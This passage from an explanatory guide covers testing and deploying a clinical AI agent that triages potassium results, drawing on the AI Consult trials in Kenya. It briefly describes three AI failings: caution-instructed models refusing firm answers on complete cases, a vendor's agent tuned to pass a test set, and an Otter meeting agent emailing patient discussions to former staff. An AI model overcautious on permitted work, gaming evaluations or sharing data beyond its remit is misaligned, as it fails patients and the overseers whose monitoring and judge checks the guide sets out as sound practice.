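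How a clinic should interpret such results depends on its mix of patients. If an agent escalated 95% of serious cases and 10% of safe ones, 96% of its escalations would be justified with Cortico's patients. In the potassium network, with five dangerous results and 45 others a week, only about half would be justified. The agent's escalation rates for serious and safe cases would be the same in both settings, but doctors in the network might soon respond less quickly to its calls.

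Instructions to be careful can also make an agent less useful. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) told four models to list missing evidence and avoid a firm answer when the evidence was insufficient. Unsafe, overconfident answers became less common, but on cases that contained all the necessary information, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%. GPT-5.5's accuracy on these cases barely fell, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's dropped by 58 percentage points. If a vendor changes the model, the clinic therefore has to measure needless escalations again, even if the instructions stay the same.

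### Right once or right every time

Most published scores come from one run per task. If a model gets a question right 90% of the time, the chance that at least one of four tries is right (pass@4) is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, while the chance that all four are right (pass^4) is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Patients need a high pass^4, because the clinic won't know which of the four answers to use.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured the gap between answering a question correctly once and answering it correctly every time. They used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get every variant in a family right on every run, they passed only 85.8% of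 families on average.

The questions were unusually likely to cause errors, because each family was built from a question that some model had already failed. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved pictures, which the potassium agent doesn't use. The exact gap therefore won't apply to this agent, but a single-run score of 97% could still hide a similar problem.

To study how agents' actions vary between runs, Bellibatlu and colleagues gave two small open models 50 MedAgentBench tasks, five times each, with identical inputs. At a setting that allows more random variation, the larger model placed orders in 43 of the tasks, and the orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In 22, all five runs failed the benchmark, so the score did not show that the agent had acted differently between runs.

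The leading models probably vary much less, but the method is still worth copying because it compares the orders and ignores harmless differences such as the time stamp.

Repeated runs can also show whether an agent's errors are random or recur on the same cases. If the potassium agent gets 3% of drafts wrong at random, about 14% of cases will go wrong at least once in five runs (1 − 0.97⁵). If it always fails on the same 3% of cases, the figure stays at 3%. Preparing every draft twice helps only against random errors, so the network should find out which kind the agent makes before adopting it.

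### When a language model marks the drafts

Suppose the network tests the agent on 900 old results, five times each. Clinicians would need 150 hours to mark all 4,500 drafts at two minutes each. A second language model, known as a judge, could mark them in far less time.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, analysed 134 studies that used LLM judges. They describe the work in three steps: write down the task and the marking criteria, set up the judge, and check its marks against those of experts. In the studies that made this check, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks.

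A judge is easiest to trust when clinicians have already decided what a right answer contains and the judge only has to look for it. NOHARM's automatic grader works this way. Wu and colleagues compared it with three physicians on 1,410 marks, using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The grader's kappa with the physicians was 0.80, and the physicians' kappa with one another was 0.78. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which is high when most drafts are fine. If 8% of the potassium drafts are faulty, a grader that passes every draft agrees with the clinicians 92% of the time but has a kappa of zero.

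Judges are less reliable when they have to decide what counts as unsafe. In Afrasyab's experiment, the careful instructions cut unsafe answers by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge, but by only 13.1 points according to a judge from another company that marked the same answers. Physicians then marked a sample without seeing the judges' decisions. The first judge had flagged every answer the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of those they considered safe.

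If a judge were that accurate on 1,000 potassium drafts, 80 of them faulty, it would flag all 80 and also 414 correct drafts. If the network treated every flagged draft as faulty, it would report an error rate of 49% when the true rate was 8%. It could still use the judge as a filter, since clinicians would have to read only the 494 flagged drafts instead of all 1,000.

What the judge can see makes a large difference. Ghafouri inserted one error into each of 416 copies of correct runs and gave the originals and the copies to six open models. The measure was the share of faulty runs that a judge flagged minus the share of correct runs that it flagged, so a judge that flags everything scores zero. For errors that left the final answer unchanged, judges who were told to look for errors step by step got these results:

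| What the judge saw | Score | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 54% |
| Also the agent's requests | 0.46 | 39% |
| Also the data that came back from the record | 0.81 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 6% |

The agent's reasoning did not help the judges here, and it made them worse at noticing values that the agent had misreported. A judge trained on medical text did worse than the general model of the same size, and it was the only judge to miss potentially dangerous overdoses. Judges and a rule-based checker together caught 97% of the errors that Ghafouri inserted. But the checker's rules cover much the same kinds of error, so they would probably catch fewer unexpected ones.

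Before the network relies on a judge, it should have two clinicians mark 200 drafts independently. An ordinary sample of 200 would contain only about 16 faulty drafts, so the network should plant one error in each of 100 good drafts and leave the other 100 unchanged. It should then calculate the judge's catch rate separately for wrong doses, wrong patients and omissions. Omissions deserve the most attention. Ghafouri cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which judges of clinical notes did little better than chance at finding them. Ordinary software with a list of the protocol's required steps may be better at finding omissions.

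Judges may also be biased towards long or fluent answers, the first of two answers, or answers from a related model. Li and colleagues suggest hiding which model wrote an answer, shuffling the order of the answers and repeating the judgment. The network should also choose a judge from a different company than the agent's model, since two copies of one model are more likely to miss the same errors. Clinicians should mark every draft for a dangerous result themselves, whatever the judge decides.

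### What 300 cases without a miss can prove

Suppose testers give the agent 300 dangerous potassium results and it misses none. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the rate were 1%, the agent would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing none of the 300.

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible after a test with no misses, they solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *n* is the number of cases. The answer is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 cases without a miss, the network can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. With 260 dangerous results a year, the agent could still miss two or three patients annually.

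| Test result (invented) | Highest plausible miss rate | Missed patients a year |
|---|---|---|
| No misses in 100 cases | 3% | About 8 |
| No misses in 300 | 1% | 2 to 3 |
| One miss in 300 | 1.6% | About 4 |
| Three misses in 300 | 2.6% | About 7 |
| No misses in 3,000 | 0.1% | One every four years |

The network sees five dangerous results a week, so it would need 60 weeks to collect 300 new ones and more than 11 years to collect 3,000. Running the same 300 cases ten times wouldn't help, because it adds no new patients. The network has to use past records, perhaps along with other clinics' records.

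### Testing on past records

The agent must see each record as it stood when the result arrived. If it can read a note from the next day saying that the patient went to hospital with a dangerously high potassium, it will easily recognise the danger. The medicine list must also be the one in use at the time, because someone may have corrected it since, and the agent would then get a more accurate record than it will find in practice.

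The network also has to decide which old results were dangerous. Two clinicians should label each case from the record as it was at the time, without seeing the agent's draft, and a third should settle disagreements. The network shouldn't simply copy what the original doctor did, because if she treated a dangerous result as routine, the test would count the agent's correct escalation as needless. What happened to the patient later can help reveal cases that all the clinicians missed.

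The original doctors' decisions are still useful as a comparison. If the doctors acted too late on six of the 300 dangerous results, the current miss rate is about 2%, and the network can judge the agent against that instead of against perfection.

Part of the collection should stay sealed until the final test. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. They deliberately trained one model on the public cases and gave another model the answers. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones. A vendor that adjusts its agent until it passes the network's 300 cases could produce the same gap in scores without meaning to cheat.

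Fixed rules already send every potassium result of 6.0 or more to the on-call doctor. Passing those cases is evidence that the rules work, but almost no evidence of how well the model works. The network should run the test twice, once with the whole system and once with the escalation rules switched off. The second run shows whether the model might notice a danger that no rule covers.

### Setting the pass marks first

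The network should write down its pass marks before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, after a miss, somebody will point out that the patient was unusual, and the mark will move. For a test with 300 dangerous results and 600 less urgent ones, the marks might be:

| Measure (invented example) | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Dangerous results left in the ordinary queue | None of 300 |
| Drafts that leave out a step the protocol requires | At most 18 of 900 |
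| Needless escalations | At most 60 of 600, or four to five a week |
| Same orders in all five runs | At least 855 of 900 |
| Draft ready within 30 minutes | At least 891 of 900 |

An agent has to meet all of these requirements. The network shouldn't combine them into one score, because fast drafts can't make up for a missed patient. A third of the test cases are dangerous, compared with a tenth of cases in the clinic, so the network also has to reweight any overall error rate before using it to predict errors in a normal week.

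A pass mark of zero misses is strict. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.2%, or about one patient every two years, would fail the test 45% of the time. If it fails, the vendor should find the cause, correct it and test the agent again on new cases. But the network has to limit the number of attempts, because an agent with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing one test and a 22% chance of passing at least one of five.

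### Patients hidden by the average

Suppose the network had allowed a few misses, and the agent found 294 of the 300 dangerous results. A rate of 98% sounds good, but the misses may not be spread evenly:

| Dangerous results (invented) | Cases | Missed | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory phones the on-call doctor | 240 | 0 | 100% |
| Laboratory doesn't phone | 60 | 6 | 90% |
| All | 300 | 6 | 98% |

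All six misses were among the 60 patients like the man with a potassium of 5.7 and failing kidneys. The network sees 52 such patients a year, so the agent would miss about five of them. The network would have been safer with an agent that missed eight of the 240 and none of the 60, even though that agent's average is lower.

Even a test with no misses would be weaker evidence for this group, because with only 60 cases a miss rate of up to 5% would still be plausible. That is again two to three patients a year. Five years of records would give the network about 260 such cases, and finding no misses among them would lower the limit to about 1.2%, or one patient every 20 months.

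The network should make the same comparison for older patients, women, men, patients with kidney disease and patients who need an interpreter. It should choose these groups before the test, because if it searches through 40 groups afterwards, a few will look bad by chance. It should check those few on new cases before drawing conclusions.

Some patient groups will have too few cases for a firm answer. If only 30 of the dangerous results belong to patients who need an interpreter, the agent could catch all 30 in the test and still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%. The network can use cases from other clinics, or leave these patients out of the agent's intended use until it has enough. If it includes them sooner, a nurse should read their results on the day they arrive.

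## Introducing the agent into care in stages

An agent that passes every test on old records has still never worked in the clinic. Live data can arrive late, patients may not answer messages, and a busy doctor may ignore a good draft. The network should therefore introduce the agent gradually and decide before each stage what would make it continue or turn back. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart rhythm drugs, recommends starting with silent validation, then support that clinicians can see, a controlled assessment and finally randomised trials. The potassium agent could follow a similar plan:

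| Stage (invented example) | Question | Condition for moving on | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent mode, 12 weeks | Does the agent do as well on live records as on old ones? | No dangerous result left in the ordinary queue; 99% of drafts ready within 30 minutes | Switch it off, since nobody has relied on it |
| Supervised pilot, four doctors, 8 weeks | Can clinicians work with the drafts safely? | Doctors catch at least 12 of 16 planted errors; no draft harms a patient | Results go straight to the doctors' inboxes again the same day |
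| Controlled trial, about four months | Do patients get better follow-up with the agent than without it? | More patients get their follow-up on time; doctors miss no more dangerous results than before | Every doctor returns to the old routine |
| Wider use, one clinic at a time | Does the agent work as well elsewhere? | Each new clinic passes two weeks of silent mode first | Switch off one clinic or one function |

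### Silent mode

In silent mode, the agent handles each potassium result as it arrives, but the software saves its drafts where no doctor can see them. Afterwards, clinicians compare the drafts with what the doctors did and what happened to the patients. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this step for high-risk uses because it tests accuracy and safety without risk to patients. Li and colleagues suggest it for language models that evaluate other models' output, before those evaluations can affect care.

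Live cases can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. For example, the laboratory's comment about burst blood cells might arrive 40 minutes after the potassium value. The old records would show the two together, but in the clinic the agent would write its draft before the comment arrived and treat a false reading as real.

Twelve weeks would give the network about 600 abnormal results, 60 of them dangerous. Even if the agent missed none of the 60, a true miss rate of 5% would still be plausible. Silent mode can therefore show whether live work resembles the earlier test, but it can't replace that test. It also doesn't test whether doctors would catch the agent's mistakes, and it can't fully test the agent's actions. For example, if the agent asks for a 3 p.m. blood test, nobody books it, so the network never learns whether the patient would have come.

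Hiding the output can also raise an ethical problem. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes a case at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. A tool called AI Consult checked clinicians' notes there, but its output was hidden from about half of the clinicians. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after the tool had logged several red warnings that the clinician couldn't see. Acting on them might have prevented the death.

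The plan for the potassium network should cover such a case. If the agent rates a result as dangerous and no clinician has opened it within two hours, the software should alert the on-call doctor. The case then no longer counts as clean data for the silent test, but the doctor can phone the patient.

### A small supervised pilot

In a pilot, a few clinicians use the agent with real patients while someone watches closely. AMIE, the Google system that interviews patients, went through one in Boston. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had it chat with 100 patients up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every chat live and had instructions to interrupt for any of four reasons:

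- an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else
- serious distress caused by the chat
- possible clinical harm
- the patient's request to stop

Afterwards, the doctor corrected any errors with the patient. None of the chats met the criteria for an interruption.

With no interruptions in 100 chats, the true interruption rate could still be as high as 3%. The patients were also relatively easy to serve. They spoke English, used a computer and had a single complaint, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health problems. Recruitment was slow, so the researchers doubled the payment to $50.

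During the live pilot, the Boston team kept AMIE's treatment plans hidden from patients and their doctors, and independent clinicians rated the plans later. The potassium network could similarly let doctors use the draft messages while keeping the proposed medicine changes hidden for another two months.

A pilot in England went further and let AI advice affect prescriptions. Navarese, Leader and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Architecture of a Generative-AI-Supported, Nonphysician-Delivered Model for GDMT Optimization*, randomised 60 patients with newly diagnosed heart failure. In one group, staff without medical training asked patients scripted questions every two weeks and entered the answers and blood results into a GPT-4-based assistant. The assistant proposed changes to heart drugs, including those in the same classes as ramipril and spironolactone. A cardiologist reviewed each proposal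 remotely before anything was prescribed.

The team had first tried the assistant on hundreds of real cases and revised its instructions when a cardiologist disagreed with it. If a patient's potassium was too high, the assistant had to withhold dose increases and recommend escalation. A committee reviewed every disagreement between the assistant and the cardiologist.

After 12 weeks, the assistant's patients were on better drug treatment and fewer of them had needed hospital care for heart failure. But they had a visit every two weeks, while the other group's visits depended on clinic capacity, and the extra visits alone could explain the difference. The cardiologists never disagreed with the assistant about safety, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they saw each proposal before deciding and may have been influenced by automation bias.

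Two reporting guidelines can serve as checklists of what to record. DECIDE-AI, for early live studies, requires a team to record who used the system, whether they used it as intended, what went wrong and every change made to the system during the study. CONSORT-AI, for randomised trials, adds 14 items to the standard CONSORT checklist, including the software version, how poor input data was handled and how the output entered into decisions. If the potassium network rewrites the agent's instructions in week three without recording the change, nobody reviewing mistakes from week five will know which version made them.

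### How AI Consult won over its users

Penda Health has given the fullest account of a staged introduction, that of its decision support tool, AI Consult. The tool isn't an agent, because it only comments on what clinicians type and can't place orders or change prescriptions. Its history is still useful to anyone introducing an agent, because the hardest part of introducing it was getting clinicians to respond to its comments.

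Most patients at Penda see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised internship. In the first version of the tool, from February 2024, clinicians clicked a button to request feedback. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

The second version, from January 2025, runs in the background whenever a clinician moves on from a field such as the diagnosis or the medicines. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which she can open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, though she can keep her decision.

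Penda's staff reached this design by trial and error. They first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Before the team added the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning appeared. Early versions gave red warnings for so many gaps in the patient's history that the team had to relax the threshold.

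On 30 January 2025, Penda switched the tool on for half the clinicians in each clinic. It tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one red warning was still unresolved at the end. At first this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, even though only one group could see the warnings. Staff then watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that the system had slowed under the load, so the advice wasn't arriving in time. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

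From March, a respected colleague in each clinic coached the others. Each clinician also saw her own left-in-red rate and how it compared with her colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

A clinic should be careful about copying the last step, ranking clinicians by how often they clear a warning. This rewards agreement, and some may agree with bad advice to improve their rank. Penda had reviewed its red warnings and found them generally sound before it began ranking clinicians. For the potassium agent, it would be safer to coach doctors on the cases where they and the pharmacist disagreed, without ranking anyone.

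### The first study of AI Consult

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits by 106 clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main period, after the coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only about 4% and could have been due to chance, which suggests that the coaching and the faster software mattered a lot.

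The raters saw only the notes, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end the typical note had 600 characters in the group using it and 490 in the other group. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29.

Patients' own reports gave weaker evidence of benefit. Of those who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group didn't feel better, a difference that could easily be chance. About 60% of patients never answered. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

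### The randomised trial

A more rigorous test of patient outcomes began four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing the patient's group.

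Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the trial didn't show a benefit.

The raw rates make the tool look slightly harmful, while the adjusted ratio makes it look helpful. The likely reason is that the two groups saw their patients in different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. At the Pipeline clinic, the shares were 2% and 13%. If failures are more common in some clinics than in others, this imbalance can reverse the result, as in an invented case with two clinics:

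| Clinic (invented) | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 2 of 200 (1.0%) | 12 of 800 (1.5%) |
| Both | 26 of 1,000 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients are in the clinic where failures are common. The adjustment compares patients within clinics and allows for differences between individual clinicians. In the real trial, the estimates favoured AI Consult in 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this is weaker support than it seems.

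The adjusted figure is the better one to use, but the result is still uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues estimate a plausible effect of between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A team planning its own trial can reduce the problem by randomising clinicians separately within each clinic.

AI Consult did improve the records. Physicians who reviewed notes from a sample of 2,000 visits rated the diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness more highly when clinicians had the tool, with the odds of a better rating about 70% higher for each. Yet clinicians with the tool were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly or to diagnose high blood pressure. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and the model cost four cents per patient.

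Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare serious harm.

### What clinicians did with the red warnings

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warnings. It rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.0% neutral. It rated the other 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so that advice could be dangerous if a clinician followed it.

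Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. It rated only 82 of the 1,000 pieces of advice below "mostly safe", so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified responses were to advice it considered at least "mostly safe". In most of these cases, clinicians had apparently ignored good advice or used only part of it.

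The trial added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool, and the first study had found little effect on treatment until Penda pushed for uptake. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult during the earlier rollout. Both could have narrowed the gap between the groups.

If a clinic had required clinicians to obey every red warning, these figures suggest they would have acted on 42 unsafe or inappropriate pieces of advice along with 918 sound ones. That might be worthwhile if the errors were minor, but the ratings don't show how badly each one could have hurt a patient.

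### Doctors who saw the same patients

Both studies of AI Consult judged clinicians' decisions from notes. An experiment in Nigeria tested whether such judgments hold up when the reviewer has met the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, had community health workers at two clinics write a care plan, get feedback from a language model and revise the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

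Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients, and after 95% of visits they said the model had helped them provide better care. But the doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. The model led to slightly fewer missing medicines, but also to more useless tests. For example, it prompted health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, and only one came back positive.

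Academic physicians who had only the written records were more favourable. For a selected group of 59 patients, they found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the revised ones. The doctors who had examined the same patients saw no clear improvement. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, which the academic physicians thought more worth treating, and they may have been right about the long-term risk. Even so, the disagreement is a reason not to judge an agent on written records alone.

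In Nigeria, the model made nearly four recommendations per patient, and about 53% of them would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's. Health workers followed a third of the recommendations, and 58% of those they followed brought the plan closer, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the good advice. The problem was different in Kenya, where clinicians apparently rejected too much good advice.

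The experiment has its own weaknesses. The health workers knew their plans wouldn't affect anyone's treatment, and the doctors' plans weren't always right. Even when the researchers gave the model the doctor's notes on the symptoms, its advice improved only a little.

### Better decisions without better outcomes

The simplest explanation for the Kenyan result is that treatment failures were too rare. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which would be a remarkable effect for a tool that comments on notes. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. His colleague Alastair Denniston points out in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary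 care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without much treatment. Better decisions would not change whether those patients recover.

Fourteen days of follow-up may also be too short to show some benefits. Michigan Public describes a four-month-old boy whom a clinical officer thought had a cold. A yellow warning about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The benefit of finding it could take years to appear. But 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection, for which two weeks is usually long enough. High blood pressure needs longer, but the tool didn't increase its diagnosis or treatment, so longer follow-up would probably have found little benefit.

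There is better evidence that clinicians ignored advice, since they fully followed fewer than one in five red warnings. If this is the main cause, more coaching should improve outcomes. A trial could test that by giving extra coaching to only some clinics.

AI Consult may have improved the notes while doing almost nothing for patients. The Nigerian experiment makes this more believable, although it used different staff and a different tool. The Kenyan data fit a modest benefit somewhat better than no benefit, but they can't distinguish between the two. A hospital that buys a similar tool can reasonably expect better records, but it shouldn't promise patients better health.

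### Few live trials of agents that act

All of these trials tested software that advises. Agents that act in the record have mostly been tested in simulations. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRA, an agent that orders tests, interprets the results and writes treatment plans. MIRA diagnosed real patients' cases more accurately than physicians did, according to EMJ's *EHR-integrated AI agent boosts clinical decisions*, but it worked in a sealed copy of a record system, so its orders reached nobody.

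*From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an agent that sorts readings from patients' home monitors by urgency. Its developers tested it on past data and say that only prospective trials can show whether it speeds up treatment or improves outcomes.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested an agent with real users. People in the United States used either a structured agent or a plain chatbot to prepare for a medical appointment. The agent left their treatment to their clinicians. Utah's prescription renewals, which the state is introducing in phases, are closer to what the potassium agent would do if it booked tests by itself.

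### A trial the network could run

The potassium network can't wait for someone else to run the right trial, but it has to choose an outcome it can measure. Suppose doctors now miss 2% of dangerous results and the network hopes to halve that rate. A trial would need about 4,600 dangerous results to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and collecting them would take nearly 18 years.

Timely follow-up is a more practical outcome to measure. Suppose 70% of abnormal results now get their repeat test within the protocol's time limit, and the network hopes for 80%. It would need about 580 results to detect that improvement if they were all independent. Results handled by the same doctor tend to be alike, so the network should increase the number by half, as the Kenyan researchers did. That makes 870 results, which would take 17 weeks to collect. Laboratory time stamps can show whether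 each repeat test was on time, so better-written notes can't inflate the measured rate.

Someone outside the project also has to watch for harm while the trial runs. In Kenya, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. The network's board could meet after the first 200 results and review each dangerous one.

### Wider use and going back

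After a successful trial, the network should add one clinic at a time. Each clinic should start with two weeks in silent mode, because its medicine lists may be less complete or its laboratory slower. Two weeks is enough to discover that a clinic's kidney results don't load, but nowhere near enough to measure safety, because the whole network has only ten dangerous results in that time.

An agent's popularity with staff isn't a reason to introduce it faster. Duke's health system opened Scout, a tool that answers questions about a patient's record, to some staff before its official launch. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes who used it and for what, but doesn't assess clinical outcomes. Heavy use shows that staff find a tool convenient, but they can like a tool, as the Nigerian health workers did, whether or not it improves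 clinical outcomes.

Before expanding the agent's use, the network should write down which events would return it to an earlier stage. If the agent leaves a dangerous result in the ordinary queue, it returns to silent mode everywhere until someone finds the cause. If doctors in one clinic catch too few planted errors, only that clinic returns to the pilot stage. A new language model starts in silent mode, even if the vendor calls it a minor update.

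A clinic can go back to working without the agent only if it has kept its old routine, with an inbox and enough staff time for all 50 abnormal results a week. It also needs to test that the agent can be turned off. During the Kenyan trial, a configuration error gave AI Consult to some clinicians who were supposed to work without it. A similar error could leave the potassium agent running after staff think they have turned it off.

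## Running the agent inside an organisation

After a successful trial, the project team usually moves on, but the agent may run for years. In that time the vendor will replace the language model, and the doctor who championed the agent may take another job. The organisation needs someone to notice when the agent gets worse and someone with the power to stop it.

### Who is in charge of what

Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, report that it is often unclear who is responsible for an individual AI tool. They describe two owners for each tool, one who understands the clinical work it affects and one who understands the software. A hospital that buys a tool from a vendor still needs a technical owner of its own, often someone from the IT department. When an owner leaves, the hospital has to name a new one.

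Joyce and colleagues would also, where possible, keep the people who oversee a tool separate from those who run it. A doctor who spent a year persuading colleagues to adopt an agent is badly placed to decide whether to suspend it. The potassium network might divide the work like this:

| Role | Who (invented example) | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical owner | The doctor who leads the potassium work | The protocol, the agent's permissions, reviewers' time |
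| Technical owner | An engineer in the network's IT department | Accounts, connections, updates and retests |
| Safety officer | A nurse who reports to neither owner | The hazard log and incident investigations; can suspend the agent at once |
| AI committee | Doctors, a nurse, a pharmacist, an engineer, a lawyer and a patient | Approves agents, can suspend them, and alone decides when a suspended agent restarts |

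The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) has a chart that names who does each activity and who answers for it. The council is an American coalition of healthcare organisations and companies, and its cybersecurity group wrote the guide. The chart sensibly makes the business owner answerable for everyday monitoring. But it makes the chief information security officer answerable for detecting and classifying incidents, and doesn't list clinical leaders among the people to consult at that step. This would work for a stolen password but not for a missed potassium result of 6.3 mmol/L, so a clinic should add its safety officer to the people consulted. The chart also names two answerable people for some activities, such as going back to an earlier model. A clinic should pick one, so that a disagreement doesn't delay an urgent decision.

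The committee can be an existing one. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, the main American guidance for hospitals, doesn't require a separate AI team. It was published by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops shared practices for using AI in healthcare. The guidance recommends that a designated person with suitable technical knowledge lead the work, and that the organisation's board receive regular reports.

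At Bryan Health, a health system that Joyce and colleagues describe, a working group first decides which proposals need a full review. Five subgroups cover clinical matters, IT and security, law, quality, and data, each with its own 12 questions. The 60 questions in a full review are reasonable for the potassium agent but too many for a program that schedules meetings.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission began offering a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI. It covers the hospital's governance, monitoring and training. Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026) notes that the certification doesn't evaluate individual products. A vendor therefore can't cite a customer's certificate as evidence that its agent is safe.

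### Agents that nobody approved

A committee can oversee only the agents it knows about. In a survey for the security vendor Imprivata, 72% of healthcare leaders reported AI tools or agents in use without formal IT approval. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) also reports that 28% of the organisations had agents in production and another 44% were testing them. The 72% figure combines agents with ordinary AI tools and doesn't show how many were in use, so it is poor evidence of how common unapproved agents are.

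In 2024, an Otter meeting agent joined a meeting of hospital doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to the 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that hospitals look for unknown AI by watching their networks for traffic to known AI services, searching their software inventories for AI components, and comparing their medical devices with the FDA's list of those that contain AI. These searches will probably miss some of the most important cases. The council warns that updates have added AI features to record systems and devices without anyone assessing them, and traffic from a record system that the hospital already trusts may not look unusual.

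The potassium network should keep a register of every agent in use. Joyce and colleagues recommend listing each tool's purpose, intended users, conditions of use and accountable person. The register also needs each agent's model version, accounts, permissions and the date those permissions expire. Once a month, the technical owner can compare the register with the record system's list of software accounts and block any unregistered account. This check won't find agents that use a doctor's own login, so the network also has to ask staff about them. Staff are more likely to declare an agent if they won't be punished for using it.

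### Questions before buying

AHRQ suggests five criteria for choosing an AI product. A buyer has to turn them into questions that a vendor can't answer with a brochure:

| AHRQ's criterion | What the potassium network could ask (invented) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in the relevant patients | How many dangerous results did you test that the laboratory wouldn't have phoned about, and how many did the agent miss? |
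| Known risks and rates of made-up content | Which errors have other customers reported, and which have you not fixed? |
| Openness about data, updates and limits | Whose language model do you use, and who decides when it changes? |
| Fit with existing systems and work | What happens to a result if our record system is down for an hour? |
| Effect on fairness, safety and decisions | How does the agent perform for patients who need an interpreter? |

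The Health Sector Coordinating Council would first ask whether the problem needs AI at all. In the potassium network, ordinary software could already book a repeat test for every mild result under the protocol. The agent is worth buying only if having it read the record and draft the rest saves enough time, or catches enough patients, to justify the reviews, tests and committee.

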